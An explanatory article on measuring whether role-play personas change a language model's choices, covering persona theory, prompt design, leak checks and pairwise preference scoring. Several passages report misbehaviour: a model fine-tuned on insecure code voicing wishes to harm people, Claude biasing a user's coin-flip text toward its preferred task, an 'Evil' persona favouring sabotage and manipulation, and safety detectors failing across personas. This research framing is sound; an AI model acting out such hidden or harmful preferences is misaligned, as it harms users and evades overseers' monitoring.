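# Role-playing personas and the implied preferences of language models: how to test whether a character changes what a model chooses

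## Characters, default behaviour and preferences in a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained to continue text, and most people know these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users often ask a chatbot to speak as somebody else, such as a pirate, a historical figure, or a shopper of a certain age and income. Researchers use the word "persona" for the character in which a model speaks and makes choices. A new persona clearly changes how the model writes, but it is much less clear whether it also changes what the model prefers, particularly on subjects left out of the character's description.

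Suppose a user gives a chatbot this description: "You are Ruth Dorsey, 58. You have settled marine insurance claims for thirty years. You arrive early, keep every receipt and lose patience with witnesses whose account changes." The user then asks Ruth to choose between proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers and writing a poem about autumn. The model picks the proof, although the description doesn't mention mathematics or poetry.

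A single choice is almost no evidence of a preference, because the same model might have picked the proof without a character too. Before crediting Ruth with an implied preference, an experimenter would want to see her choose proofs over poems clearly more often than the model does by default, across many proofs and many poems. If the default model picks the proof 60 times in 100 and Ruth picks it 62 times (the figures are invented), the difference is too small to credit her with a preference of her own. If she picks it 90 times, she probably has one. The evidence would be stronger if the preference also fit her character, and here it does, because someone who wants an account to hold up might well enjoy a task whose answer is either valid or not.

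A model's default behaviour usually fits the character it is asked to play. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put characters from books and scripts into simulated stories and compared each character's action, at every decision point, with what the model did without the persona. In three-quarters of the choices, the default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model held back by default and the character would have pressed on. An experimenter who only counts choices that fit the character will therefore overestimate the persona's effect, because many of those choices would have fit without it.

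Several groups need to know whether a persona changes a model's choices or only its voice. Some researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and they want a persona with a given age, job and region to answer questions its description doesn't cover. If only the voice changes, the answers reflect the model's default preferences. Shopping agents raise a similar problem, and *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) tests whether a second model can recover a role-playing agent's preferences from its behaviour. People who check models for safety worry that a model that behaves well by default may have different preferences under another persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that detectors trained on a model's internal states under one persona may fail under another. They also address people who study whether AI systems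 have interests that matter morally. They argue that having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences, which makes personas more likely candidates than models, though they do not claim that either can feel anything.

### How a text predictor comes to play characters

Given a sequence of words or word-pieces w₁ … wₙ, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The system draws one piece from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Characters come from the training text rather than from this procedure, because people wrote that text and much of it is about people.

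Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a short story from a base model, a model that has had only this first stage of training. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. Nobody can continue that story well without keeping track of what David wants. Jacob Andreas made the general point in 2022. As *When Agents Shop for You* summarises his argument, a model that learns from human text learns to represent the agents who produced it, and a prompt then narrows the model down to one of them.

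Developers can turn a language model into a chatbot by formatting its input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", preceded by some sample exchanges. One early experiment used fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. The most likely continuation of such a transcript is another helpful reply. In a further stage called post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the Assistant persona, the character users get unless they ask for another.

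### The Assistant as the baseline

Language models play the Assistant by default, so experimenters can elicit it by leaving out the persona description. Gilg and colleagues did this. To check whether the empty prompt itself affected the results, they measured how strongly Google's Gemma-3-27B favoured each of 200 tasks, once with no persona and once with the line "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.975, where 1 is perfect.

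Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default inside three models with openly available parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, then averaged its internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) into a typical pattern for each role. The direction along which these patterns differed most had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the range from the consultants' end, but well inside the range on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues call the line from the average role to the default the Assistant Axis. They could examine the base version of only one model, and it had nearly the same directions, which suggests that post-training selects a character from a space that already existed. They conclude that post-training ties models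 to that character "only loosely".

The axis measures how closely a reply resembles the Assistant's replies. A persona could be far from the Assistant on this axis, talking like a ghost, for example, and still choose the same tasks as the Assistant.

Other evidence also suggests that the Assistant is central among a model's personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked a model speaking as one persona to judge whether it had written a given text. The further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88). Distinctive personas used the Assistant as their reference point, but the Assistant had no such reference point itself. On this reading, the Assistant is the model's "self", to the extent that the model has one.

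### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of what happens when a model speaks as a character. Given a description and the start of a dialogue, a model that has learned its training text well will produce what a reader would expect from a person who fits the description. Taken at face value, this account predicts the character's implied preferences. If people like Ruth tend to prefer proofs, a good continuation has her choosing the proof.

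But they think it is misleading to compare a model to an actor who has studied a part, because an actor settles the character's history and tastes beforehand and a model does not. Instead, the model maintains what they call a superposition, a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far. They take this idea, and the talk of a "simulator" running many "simulacra", from the online writer janus. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and has it reveal the object. If the user then regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier reply, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

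Ruth's taste in tasks is undetermined in the same way as the object. Many Ruths fit the three sentences about her, and a few of them surely prefer writing verse. A single choice samples only one of them, so a test should measure how often the model chooses the proof over many fresh starts. Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar check for false statements. When the reply is regenerated several times, a model that is making things up gives widely varying answers, whereas a model playing an honest but misinformed character gives nearly the same answer each time. They also note an exception, which is that a model that first writes hidden notes can fix the object there. Models that reason at length before answering might fix Ruth's tastes in the same way.

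On this account, the simulator has no preferences. Only the characters appear to have them, and with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". But the argument concerns base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it applies after post-training, when the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. This is a large exception because the chatbots whose preferences people most want to know have all gone through post-training.

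### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, continue the argument with their persona selection model, which claims that post-training leaves the basic picture intact. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant with Hamlet: one can sensibly discuss Hamlet's goals and beliefs although he isn't real, and the same goes for a character that a model enacts.

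A forum copy of *the persona selection model* contains the formal version. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each training episode, an input x with an output y, then serves as evidence. Guesses that predicted y gain weight and guesses that predicted something else lose it. For a guess h about the character, Bayes' rule would put it this way:

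p(h | x, y) ∝ p(h) · p(y | x, h)

The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues think the strictest reading, that post-training is only this kind of updating, goes beyond the evidence.

Training a model on narrow conduct should therefore change its broader character. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, and put the number of US states at 38. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the model infers what sort of person would behave as it was trained to. By the same process, a model told to play an insurance adjuster could presumably infer a liking for proofs. But the models in these studies were trained on many examples, and a three-sentence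 prompt is a much slighter intervention. The results make implied preferences plausible but don't show that a prompt produces them.

A chat model told to be Ruth may produce either Ruth or the Assistant doing an impression of her. Lu and colleagues saw something like the latter with roles close to the default Assistant, such as lawyer, where the models typically took on the role but still described themselves as AI.

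### Whether anything behind the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own purposes that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, they place a "router", a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona suits a goal learned in training. They also consider an actor, a second human-like persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the part.

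One of their experiments bears directly on Ruth because it shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that is not in the Assistant's voice. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, in which heads would assign Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes (a dice probability problem) and tails one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water). They then had the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model systematically favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base version stayed near even odds.

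This could be explained by a shoggoth, a single agent behind all the personas, or by what Marks and colleagues call persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits show up in everything the model writes. They do not think the result settles which view is right. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a shared influence on preferences across several prompted personas, which counts somewhat against a shoggoth. Leakage is the more practical concern here because, if it is common, some of Ruth's choices will be the Assistant's, and her own preferences will look weaker than they should for her character.

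### Kinds of preference and three explanations

A revealed preference is what a model picks when offered options, as when Ruth chooses the proof 90 times in 100. A self-reported preference is what it says it likes when asked, as when Ruth rates writing poems at 2 out of 10. A model that had picked up only Ruth's manner could still complain about poetry in her voice, so choices are better evidence here than ratings. Experimenters mostly collect choices by offering tasks two at a time.

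Persona prompts can describe a character explicitly or implicitly. An explicit description names topics or kinds of task that the character likes or dislikes. For example, Gilg and colleagues' mathematician prompt includes the words "You gravitate toward proofs, competition math, formal logic" and describes creative writing as a waste of time. An implicit description, like Ruth's, gives the character's life, circumstances and manner but leaves out everything the experimenter means to test. Whether a description is implicit therefore depends on the test. Ruth's is implicit for tasks involving poems and proofs, but hardly for one about insurance law.

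When a persona prompt seems to work, there are three explanations to tell apart. One is that the model changes only its voice. In that case, Ruth sounds curt and punctual, but her choices match the Assistant's as closely as two runs of the Assistant match each other.

Another possibility is that the model obeys preferences written in the prompt. If Ruth's description includes "You love mathematics and find poetry tedious", she chooses proofs, and without that sentence she returns to the default. The sentence never changes her choices on other topics. Obedience can still involve some judgement. Gilg and colleagues combined a love of cheese with a distaste for mathematics in one prompt, then offered mathematics problems about cheese, with no instruction about which preference should take priority.

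The last explanation is that the model infers values from the character and applies them to new topics. If so, Ruth's choices should shift together, even if the prompt contains no sentence about tasks. If she likes proofs because she wants things to hold up, she should also lean towards checking a contract and away from open-ended brainstorming. The model might instead make a cruder inference, applying a learned stereotype that insurance people like numbers to mathematics and nothing else. That would still be a preference nobody wrote down, but it would rest on a single association.

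These explanations can all hold for the same character, on different topics. When the prompt describes the character explicitly, obedience and inference predict the same choice on every topic it names, so measuring choices on those topics cannot distinguish the two.

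## Writing a character whose preferences are implied and not stated

To test whether a model infers a character's preferences, an experimenter has to keep them out of the character's description. This is harder than it seems, because the easiest way to give a character a preference is to state it, and most published persona prompts do this at some point. It helps to sort these prompts by how much they leave the model to infer.

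### From stated tastes to a bare life

The most explicit personas consist only of a stated preference. Gilg and colleagues used prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", then offered tasks about cheese. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project on the forum LessWrong, covers eight such subjects, including gardening, astronomy and rainy weather, with six specially written tasks for each. A model that picks the cheese task after reading "You adore cheese" is following an instruction. A study of implied preferences can still use these prompts to check its measurement. If "You adore cheese" doesn't shift choices towards cheese, something is wrong with the measurement, and a null result for a subtler character would be uninformative.

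A slightly less direct method is to change a single sentence in a biography. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies and varied only the last sentence. One version ended "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", another "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull", and a control "You love collecting vintage postcards". The last sentence still states a preference outright, but the other nine are constant, so they can't explain a difference between versions. The earlier report mostly compared the fascinated version with the bored one. Under the neutral biography, the model already liked some of the target tasks so much that extra enthusiasm had little room to show. Anyone copying the design should also report the postcards version, because without it readers can't tell whether the fascinated sentence or the bored one caused the difference.

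Further along are characters built out of their favourite tasks. Gilg and colleagues' main experiments use six, each described in a paragraph:

| Character | Named as attractive | Named as unattractive |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | proofs, competition mathematics, formal logic | creative writing, emotional discussion, brainstorming, vague summaries |
| Strategist | persuasion, debate, negotiation, business planning, legal argument | basic questions, friendly emails, homework help |
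| Slacker | one-sentence facts, short summaries, quick definitions | long proofs, hard coding, long creative writing, deep analysis |
| Aura (an AI that believes it has experiences) | philosophical reflection, introspection, talk about mind and meaning | formatting, mechanical retrieval, impersonal technical work |
| Evil | threatening messages, toxic content, sabotage, manipulation | teaching, making something beautiful, solving people's problems |
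| Contrarian | controversial and overlooked topics | standard essays, predictable homework |

Some of these prompts include a rule for the choice itself. Aura's says "Given two tasks, you would rather do the one that honors your inner life", which nearly describes the experiment. The slacker's rule is to pick "whichever task you can finish faster". The contrarian's prompt is unusual in mentioning little subject matter. Its rule is to take whatever most people would refuse, so the model has to infer other people's tastes rather than the character's.

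On the topics they name, these prompts test whether the model follows a description much more than whether it can infer preferences from one. This suited Gilg and colleagues, who wanted characters with clearly different preferences so they could compare what happened inside the model. They measured the preferences of fifteen candidates on 500 tasks, grouped the candidates by those preferences and picked from different groups, adding Aura separately. Because they wanted characters whose preferences had measurably changed, their final six are a poor guide to how much a typical persona changes a model's preferences.

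The paragraphs can still provide some evidence of whether the model infers preferences on topics they omit. The strategist's paragraph doesn't mention fiction, so a change in the model's choices about fiction would be harder to attribute to obedience. The mathematician's doesn't mention coding, but "anything with a definitive correct answer" covers much of it.

The earlier report claims more for its own four characters, whose preferences supposedly "emerge implicitly from their identity", but even the abbreviated prompts it prints contain stated preferences. Celestine, an aesthete who studied comparative literature at the Sorbonne, finds mathematics "repulsive" and coding "barbaric", and both were test topics. The prompt for Damien Kross, a sadist, includes "constructive tasks disgust you", which settles most of the remaining questions. The preferences of Mortivex, a villain, are somewhat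 more implicit. He enjoys chaos and manipulation and despises wholesomeness, which are tastes rather than tasks, but the test included harmful requests, and a preference for those follows easily from his tastes.

Glenn, a pragmatist from Cedar Rapids with a background in agricultural business, is the closest to an implicit character. But his prompt includes "abstract theorising leaves you cold", which is nearly a statement about proofs, and a matching clause about practical problems. Without those two clauses, his printed description would be about as implicit as Ruth Dorsey's.

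Ruth's description is at the implicit end, giving only her life and temperament. The difficulty with such a description is including enough detail that bears on the test topics. Without it, the model has no basis for inferring the character's preferences, so an unchanged ranking would not show that it is unable to infer them. Ruth's receipts and her impatience with shifting accounts are included to provide that detail.

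### Life stories written by models

Researchers who simulate survey respondents use an apparent shortcut, letting a model write each persona's life story. They used to rely on one-line prompts such as "Respond as if you are a 35-year-old Hispanic woman". *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), by Moon and colleagues, replaced these with backstories, which a model wrote freely from an open prompt. Since a life story may never mention the narrator's demographics, the researchers estimated them afterwards by giving each persona a demographic survey. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) turned the stories into longer interviews and had a model review them for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) offers the method as an open platform, with interview questions from the American Voices Project, a Stanford study.

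These backstories can leave demographics implicit, but the method doesn't prevent them from stating tastes. A narrator might mention a love of novels, and that may be the preference someone else wants to test.

The model that writes the description also adds its own preferences. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. They started with census facts, then had the model add measurable attributes such as income, followed by subjective ones such as political affiliation and leisure preferences. The most detailed personas were free descriptions. The more the model had written, the further simulated votes were to the left of real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, where Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes, the most detailed personas gave every state to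 the Democrats. Model-written detail also shifted choices towards a more expensive but greener car over a cheap one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and "La La Land" over "Transformers". The descriptions also became more positive in tone.

Li, Chen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with for the questions about cars, degrees and films, so those results show a drift but don't establish error. They also don't show that the voting model inferred anything, because the sample persona in the paper lists "Democrat" among its attributes, and the model could choose a Democratic vote from that label alone. Part of the bias is therefore in preferences that the writing model stated outright. If a model wrote a life for Ruth, it could add similar details that nobody had chosen, and the experimenter might mistake the model's preferences for hers.

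*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result, that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personality scores closer to the human distribution. The two findings are compatible, because a richer description could make questionnaire answers more human while skewing votes and purchases. Writing unlikely people is not enough to escape stereotypes either. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that bias can grow when a persona combines traits that rarely occur together in real surveys.

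Writing a handful of test characters by hand is safer than having a model write them. If a model must write them, it should also write the neutral characters used for comparison, so that its writing tendencies affect both sets.

### Checking for leaks

However careful the author, a description can give away a test topic without naming it. A leak check takes four steps:

1. List the test topics, with a few sample tasks for each. A label such as "knowledge questions" covers too much to search for.
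2. Search the description for each topic, then for near synonyms and for things that go with it. For mathematics, these would include numbers, sums, puzzles and logic. For bookkeeping, they would include Ruth's receipts.
3. Show the description to readers who know nothing about the experiment. Give them a long list of topics, some of them decoys, and ask which ones the test will cover. Have them underline the words behind each guess.
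4. Replace the suspect sentences one at a time with neutral sentences of similar length, and measure the choices again after each replacement.

Correct guesses by readers aren't always a problem, so what they underline matters more than how many guesses they get right. A reader who underlines "keep every receipt" and guesses bookkeeping has found a leak. Another might underline the witnesses whose account changes and guess proofs, because Ruth wants things to hold up. That is the inference the experimenter hopes the model will make. If readers could guess nothing, the description would probably imply nothing either.

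The replacements need similar care. If a preference vanishes when a sentence that mentions its topic is removed, the model was following that sentence. If the preference weakens gradually as general remarks about Ruth's conduct are removed, it probably came from her character.

Replacing one sentence at a time can also miss a leak that occurs twice. Suppose Ruth keeps every receipt and also balances her chequebook on Sundays. Either detail alone might be enough to make her choose bookkeeping, so removing only one changes nothing. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the surrounding text can matter. The paper splits a question about two flights into words and measures how the choice changes when each word appears alone and when it is removed from the complete question. Effects are given in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing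 the cheaper flight. For the model Muse Glimmer, the more expensive flight's price of $350 pushed the choice 0.25 towards that flight when it appeared alone. In the complete question, the same price pushed the choice 1.50 towards the cheaper flight.

An experimenter can use both measurements by removing each suspect sentence on its own from the full description, and adding each one on its own to a description that has none of them. With five suspect sentences, this takes twelve versions, including the full description and the stripped one. Testing every combination would take thirty-two, which is still practical if the list of tasks is short.

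### The prediction key

A clean description shows that the model wasn't told what to prefer, but it doesn't establish what the character ought to prefer, so almost any result can seem fitting afterwards. If Ruth, a claims adjuster, turned out to like poetry, someone could explain it by saying that adjusters spend their days reading other people's stories.

The remedy is to write a prediction key before measuring anything. The key lists the topics that should move up or down relative to the Assistant. In Ruth's key, proofs and contract checking might move up, poems and open-ended brainstorming might move down, and recipes might stay where they are. Each entry needs a short reason, which shows whether the prediction rests on one of Ruth's values ("she wants an answer that holds up") or on a stereotype about insurance people. The key should also include topics that are expected not to move,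 because a persona that shifts everything at random will get some of the directions right.

At least three people should write the key independently, seeing the description and the topics but no results. The author can contribute a version, but it shouldn't be the only one, because the author knows why Ruth was created. The tested model shouldn't write the key alone either. Any stereotypes it has about adjusters would shape both its predictions and its choices, so the two would agree whether or not the character implied anything.

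The usual way to measure agreement between raters is with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives about 0. Suppose two raters mark ten topics up or down and agree on eight, using each label ten times between them. Then Dₒ is 0.2, and Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the twenty differ, which is 200/380, or about 0.53. This makes α 0.62, lower than the raw agreement of 80% because α corrects for agreement expected by chance. With three labels (up, unchanged, down), an ordinal version of α treats up versus down as a larger disagreement than up versus unchanged. The key should exclude topics on which the raters disagree, since the description doesn't determine their labels.

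People agree only moderately on such judgements. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, had three graduate students rate how well replies in a dialogue fitted a personality profile. Agreement between the raters (alpha) was 0.69 when the alternative was the opposite trait, such as low instead of high openness, and 0.57 when it was a near miss. In one near miss, about a friend who has finished writing a book, the highly agreeable character thanks the other person for their kindness. The highly extraverted character proposes dinner and drinks to celebrate, which is also friendly but not distinctively agreeable.

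The near misses were even harder for language models than for people. Each item had one fitting case and two non-fitting ones, and a judge had to score the fitting case above both to succeed. GPT-5.4, the best of the models that gave a single overall score, succeeded on 46.6% of items, while the human raters succeeded on 75% of a sample of 50. These figures exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because ties counted as failures and a five-point scale produces many ties. When a tie earned half a point, GPT-5.4 scored 79% on the comparisons and the human raters scored about 90%. With opposite traits instead of near misses, GPT-5.4 was right 97% of the time.

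Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether a judge can recognise a fitting reply. Predicting which of two tasks a character would choose is a different skill, and possibly a harder one, because a reply's tone offers clues. Still, the results give some idea of how far to trust a model as an extra rater. It can probably tell a careful person's preferences from a careless person's, but it is more likely to go wrong when separating carefulness from, say, a need for control. It may do better with narrower questions. Qwen2.5, a much smaller model, reached 68.2% on the near misses when it judged a reply's aim, attitude and style separately, although the finer scoring also removed most ties. For a key, this suggests asking the model about one topic at a time.

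When the key is written matters as much as what it contains. Mohammadi uses the term "prompt hacking" for choosing a wording, deliberately or not, because of the result it produces, and recommends writing down the whole plan before the model answers anything. With personas, an experimenter who has seen the choices may be tempted to change the predictions to fit them, or to change the description until Ruth chooses as predicted. Revising the description is acceptable during a pilot, but the final version then needs new tasks and a key written by people who haven't seen the pilot.

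### Neutral characters and rewordings

Some of the difference between Ruth and the Assistant may come from assigning any persona at all. Mohammadi gave Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, a choice between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Without a persona, it chose the cheaper flight with probability 0.915. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer", which specifies no tastes or demographics, lowered that probability to 0.562, close to indifference.

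The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" had no comparable effect on the older Gemma-3-27B, whose scores barely changed (the correlation of 0.975 mentioned earlier). The two results are compatible because a correlation over 200 tasks can stay high even when a few individual choices change a lot, and because the model already plays a helpful assistant by default, while a consumer is a different character.

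The consumer effect may not even depend on the word "consumer". With no persona, five blank lines after the flight question lowered the same model's probability to 0.593, and across all the numbers of blank lines that Mohammadi tried, it ranged from 0.469 to 0.967. The one-sentence persona therefore moved the choice no further than blank lines could. Describing a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying raised the probability almost to 1, a shift of about 13 in log-odds, compared with a full range of 3.5 for blank lines. But that description states the preference explicitly, because price was one of the two things being compared. Adding the consumer's age, job and travel habits then made no visible difference, because the probability was already close to 1. To learn what such details imply on their own, an experimenter would have to drop the sentence about prices.

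Testing Ruth requires three kinds of control. A minimal persona, such as "You are a person", measures the effect of having any persona at all. A description of a neutral character, equal in length to Ruth's and including a job, an age and a few habits, measures the effect of reading somebody's biography. No character is neutral on every topic (a florist may lean towards poetry), so it is better to write five and check whether Ruth's choices fall outside their range. The third control is a reworded description of Ruth with the same facts. All of these texts should go in the same place in the prompt. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system prompt, so Gilg and colleagues put their personas in the user's message, before the task.

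Repeating an unchanged prompt averages out the randomness in sampling but not the effects of phrasing, so it can't replace the rewordings. Mohammadi put the word "only" before the $200 price in 1,024 versions of the flight question that differed in wording and layout. In Muse Glimmer, "only" made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 versions, less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248. Someone who tested just the original wording would have concluded that the word makes the cheaper flight more likely. The wording of a persona could mislead in the same way, so a preference should count as Ruth's only if it keeps its direction across several versions of her description and of the question.

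### The slacker rewritten

Gilg and colleagues' slacker is a good character to convert, because a single trait, the avoidance of effort, lies behind all the tasks in his prompt. The explicit version names one-sentence facts and short summaries as attractive, and proofs, coding, long stories and deep analysis as unattractive. The implicit version has to show the trait in a life where none of those tasks comes up:

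> You are Dale Pruitt, 41. You have worked the night desk at a motel off the interstate for nine years. You leave the dishes until there are no clean forks. Your porch light went out in spring, and you have learned to find the lock by feel. When a guest asks for a towel, you point at the closet.

The description leaves out the word "lazy" so that the model has to infer the trait. But it touches on cleaning, household repairs and hotels, which could affect the model's choices on tasks about them. The author should either remove those tasks from the test or change those details.

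A key for Dale would list quick factual questions and yes-or-no judgements as becoming more preferred, and long proofs, long stories and detailed analyses as becoming less preferred. These predictions are useful because they run against the model's default. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers mathematics and fiction when it has no persona, so the Dale persona could lower those preferences considerably.

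The best control for Dale is a second Dale of the same age and job, described at the same length. The second Dale washes each fork after using it, replaced the bulb the same evening and takes the towel up to the room himself. Any stereotype about motel clerks applies equally to both men. If the first Dale avoids long proofs more than the second, the habits are the likely reason. If both avoid them equally, the model is probably responding to the job.

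## Measuring the character's choices and turning them into a ranking

According to Dale Pruitt's key, quick factual questions should rise in the ranking and long proofs should fall. To test this, the experimenter ranks the same options once for Dale and once for the Assistant, and only the persona prompt may differ between the two runs. She collects options from many topics and shows the model two at a time, and the model picks one. She shows each pair in both orders or in a random order, and repeats the questions in fresh conversations. A statistical model then turns the picks into a utility score for each option, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one option beats the other.

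### Tasks, outcomes and opinions

Gilg and colleagues had their model choose which of two requests to complete, so a character that picks a proof then has to write it. This choice is closer to conduct than a remark about proofs would be, because it commits the model to some work. But tasks differ in more than topic. A model may pass over a proof because it is long, or a request about poisons because it refuses such requests from anyone. If one collection supplies most of a topic's tasks, as competition problems can for mathematics, a liking for mathematics is hard to separate from a liking for short, tidy questions. Taking each topic's tasks from several sources and matching them roughly for length reduces the problem. For Dale, length is part of the prediction, so each topic should include both short and long tasks.

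*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used outcomes instead. It presented models with pairs drawn from 500 short statements about the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked which they would prefer. Almost anything can be compared on one scale this way. But the model's answer has no consequences, and the paper itself classes such answers as stated preferences. Some outcomes also suit a human better than an AI assistant. If Ruth Dorsey wants the kayak more than the Assistant does, the reason may simply be that she has a body and could use it, in which case any human character would want it more. Neutral characters are therefore even more important with outcomes than with tasks.

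Opinions can be compared with human survey answers, but the model may remember the answer. Mazeika and colleagues also had a model choose as various American politicians, with prompts as short as "You are Joe Biden". The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. These prompts mention no preferences, but they are hardly useful as implicit descriptions, because the training text is full of what these people think. Nobody has written about Ruth's views on carbon taxes, so the model would have to guess them from her age and job, and an opinion test would probably measure stereotypes. Tasks are the better main measure for a character like her, with outcomes as a second check.

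### Asking the question

Mazeika and colleagues labeled the two options A and B and told the model to answer with a single letter. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so a 60–40 preference looks like 100–0 and repeating the question adds little. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, average scores hardly changed with temperature (correlations above 0.99) and depended more on the number of repeats.

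Ten repeats are still few for judging any one pair. If a model is indifferent between two tasks, the first will win three to seven of the ten repeats about 90% of the time, so a 7–3 result can look like a preference when there is none. This affects the ranking less because each task is also compared with many others, and the errors partly cancel.

Mazeika and colleagues also translated the question into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it and replaced the option letters with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The two GPT-4o models' scores correlated strongly across these versions, which suggests that the overall ranking depends little on how the question is presented. However, these checks used the models' default character, so an experimenter should repeat some of them with Ruth's description in place.

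### From picks to scores

Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the appeal of an option as something that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here μ(o) is the option's average appeal, which serves as its utility score, and σ(o) is how much that appeal varies. On each occasion, the option with the greater appeal wins. The probability that x beats y is then

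P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ and σ that make the recorded picks most probable.

Unlike a list of percentages, the formula can predict choices between tasks that have not yet been compared. In an invented example, A is checking a contract, B is writing a proof and C is writing a poem. Assume the square root equals 1 for every pair, so that only the gap between scores matters. Ruth picks A over B 84% of the time, and since Φ(1.0) is 0.84, A's score is 1.0 above B's. She picks B over C 69% of the time, so B's score is 0.5 above C's. A's score should therefore be 1.5 above C's, and Ruth should pick A over C about 93% of the time. The experimenter has not yet asked her to choose between A and C, so this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

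Suppose she then asks, and Ruth picks the contract over the poem only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.25. The first thing to rule out is chance. If the true figure were 93%, a result as low as 12 out of 20 would occur only about twice in 100,000 experiments, but the 84% and the 69% are estimates too, and after 20 picks each could easily be off by ten points. If the mismatch remains after several hundred picks, the three tasks cannot be placed on one scale, even if their spreads are allowed to differ. Giving the proof a very small spread and the poem a very large one can lower the prediction for the contract over the poem from 93% towards 69%, but no lower.

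A result of 60% would still leave the three tasks in a consistent order, because Ruth prefers the contract to the proof, the proof to the poem and the contract to the poem. But the distances between the tasks would be inconsistent. The model would weigh the poem differently depending on which task it was compared with, so a single score for the poem would mislead anyone who used it to predict new choices.

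### Choosing which pairs to offer

With a small set of options, an experimenter can offer the model every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) did this for 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs. With each pair repeated ten times, this took 102,960 calls. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, so 6,000 tasks make about 18 million pairs, and the comparisons have to be repeated for each persona.

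Mazeika and colleagues therefore select pairs as they go. They begin with a random set in which every option appears equally often, collect the model's choices and fit the scores. They then choose a batch of pairs they have not yet offered, whose options have similar scores and few comparisons so far. They offer these pairs, fit the scores again and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they relax the thresholds and then fill any remaining places with random pairs. This gave more accurate scores than random selection for the same number of questions.

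Under the Thurstonian formula, one pick from an evenly matched pair carries about five times as much information about the gap between the options as one from a pair that the model decides 98 to 2, because the result is harder to predict. If the model picks A over B ten times out of ten, those picks suggest that the gap is large but not how large. Estimating its size requires comparisons with options that fall between A and B.

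Adaptive selection chooses new pairs based on earlier picks, so Ruth and the Assistant will end up answering different sets of questions. Both should also answer the same set of random pairs, kept out of the fitting. Their answers to these pairs can be compared directly, without relying on the Thurstonian model. The random pairs also provide a fairer test of the scores than the adaptively selected pairs, which are deliberately difficult.

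### How repeatable the scores are

The earlier report from Gilg's project measured Gemma-3-27B's preferences over 10,000 tasks with about 15 comparisons per task. If each comparison counts for both of its tasks, that is roughly 75,000 comparisons out of 50 million possible pairs. Three further runs with different random seeds gave scores that correlated with the original scores at 0.94, so this sparse sampling produces much the same ranking each time.

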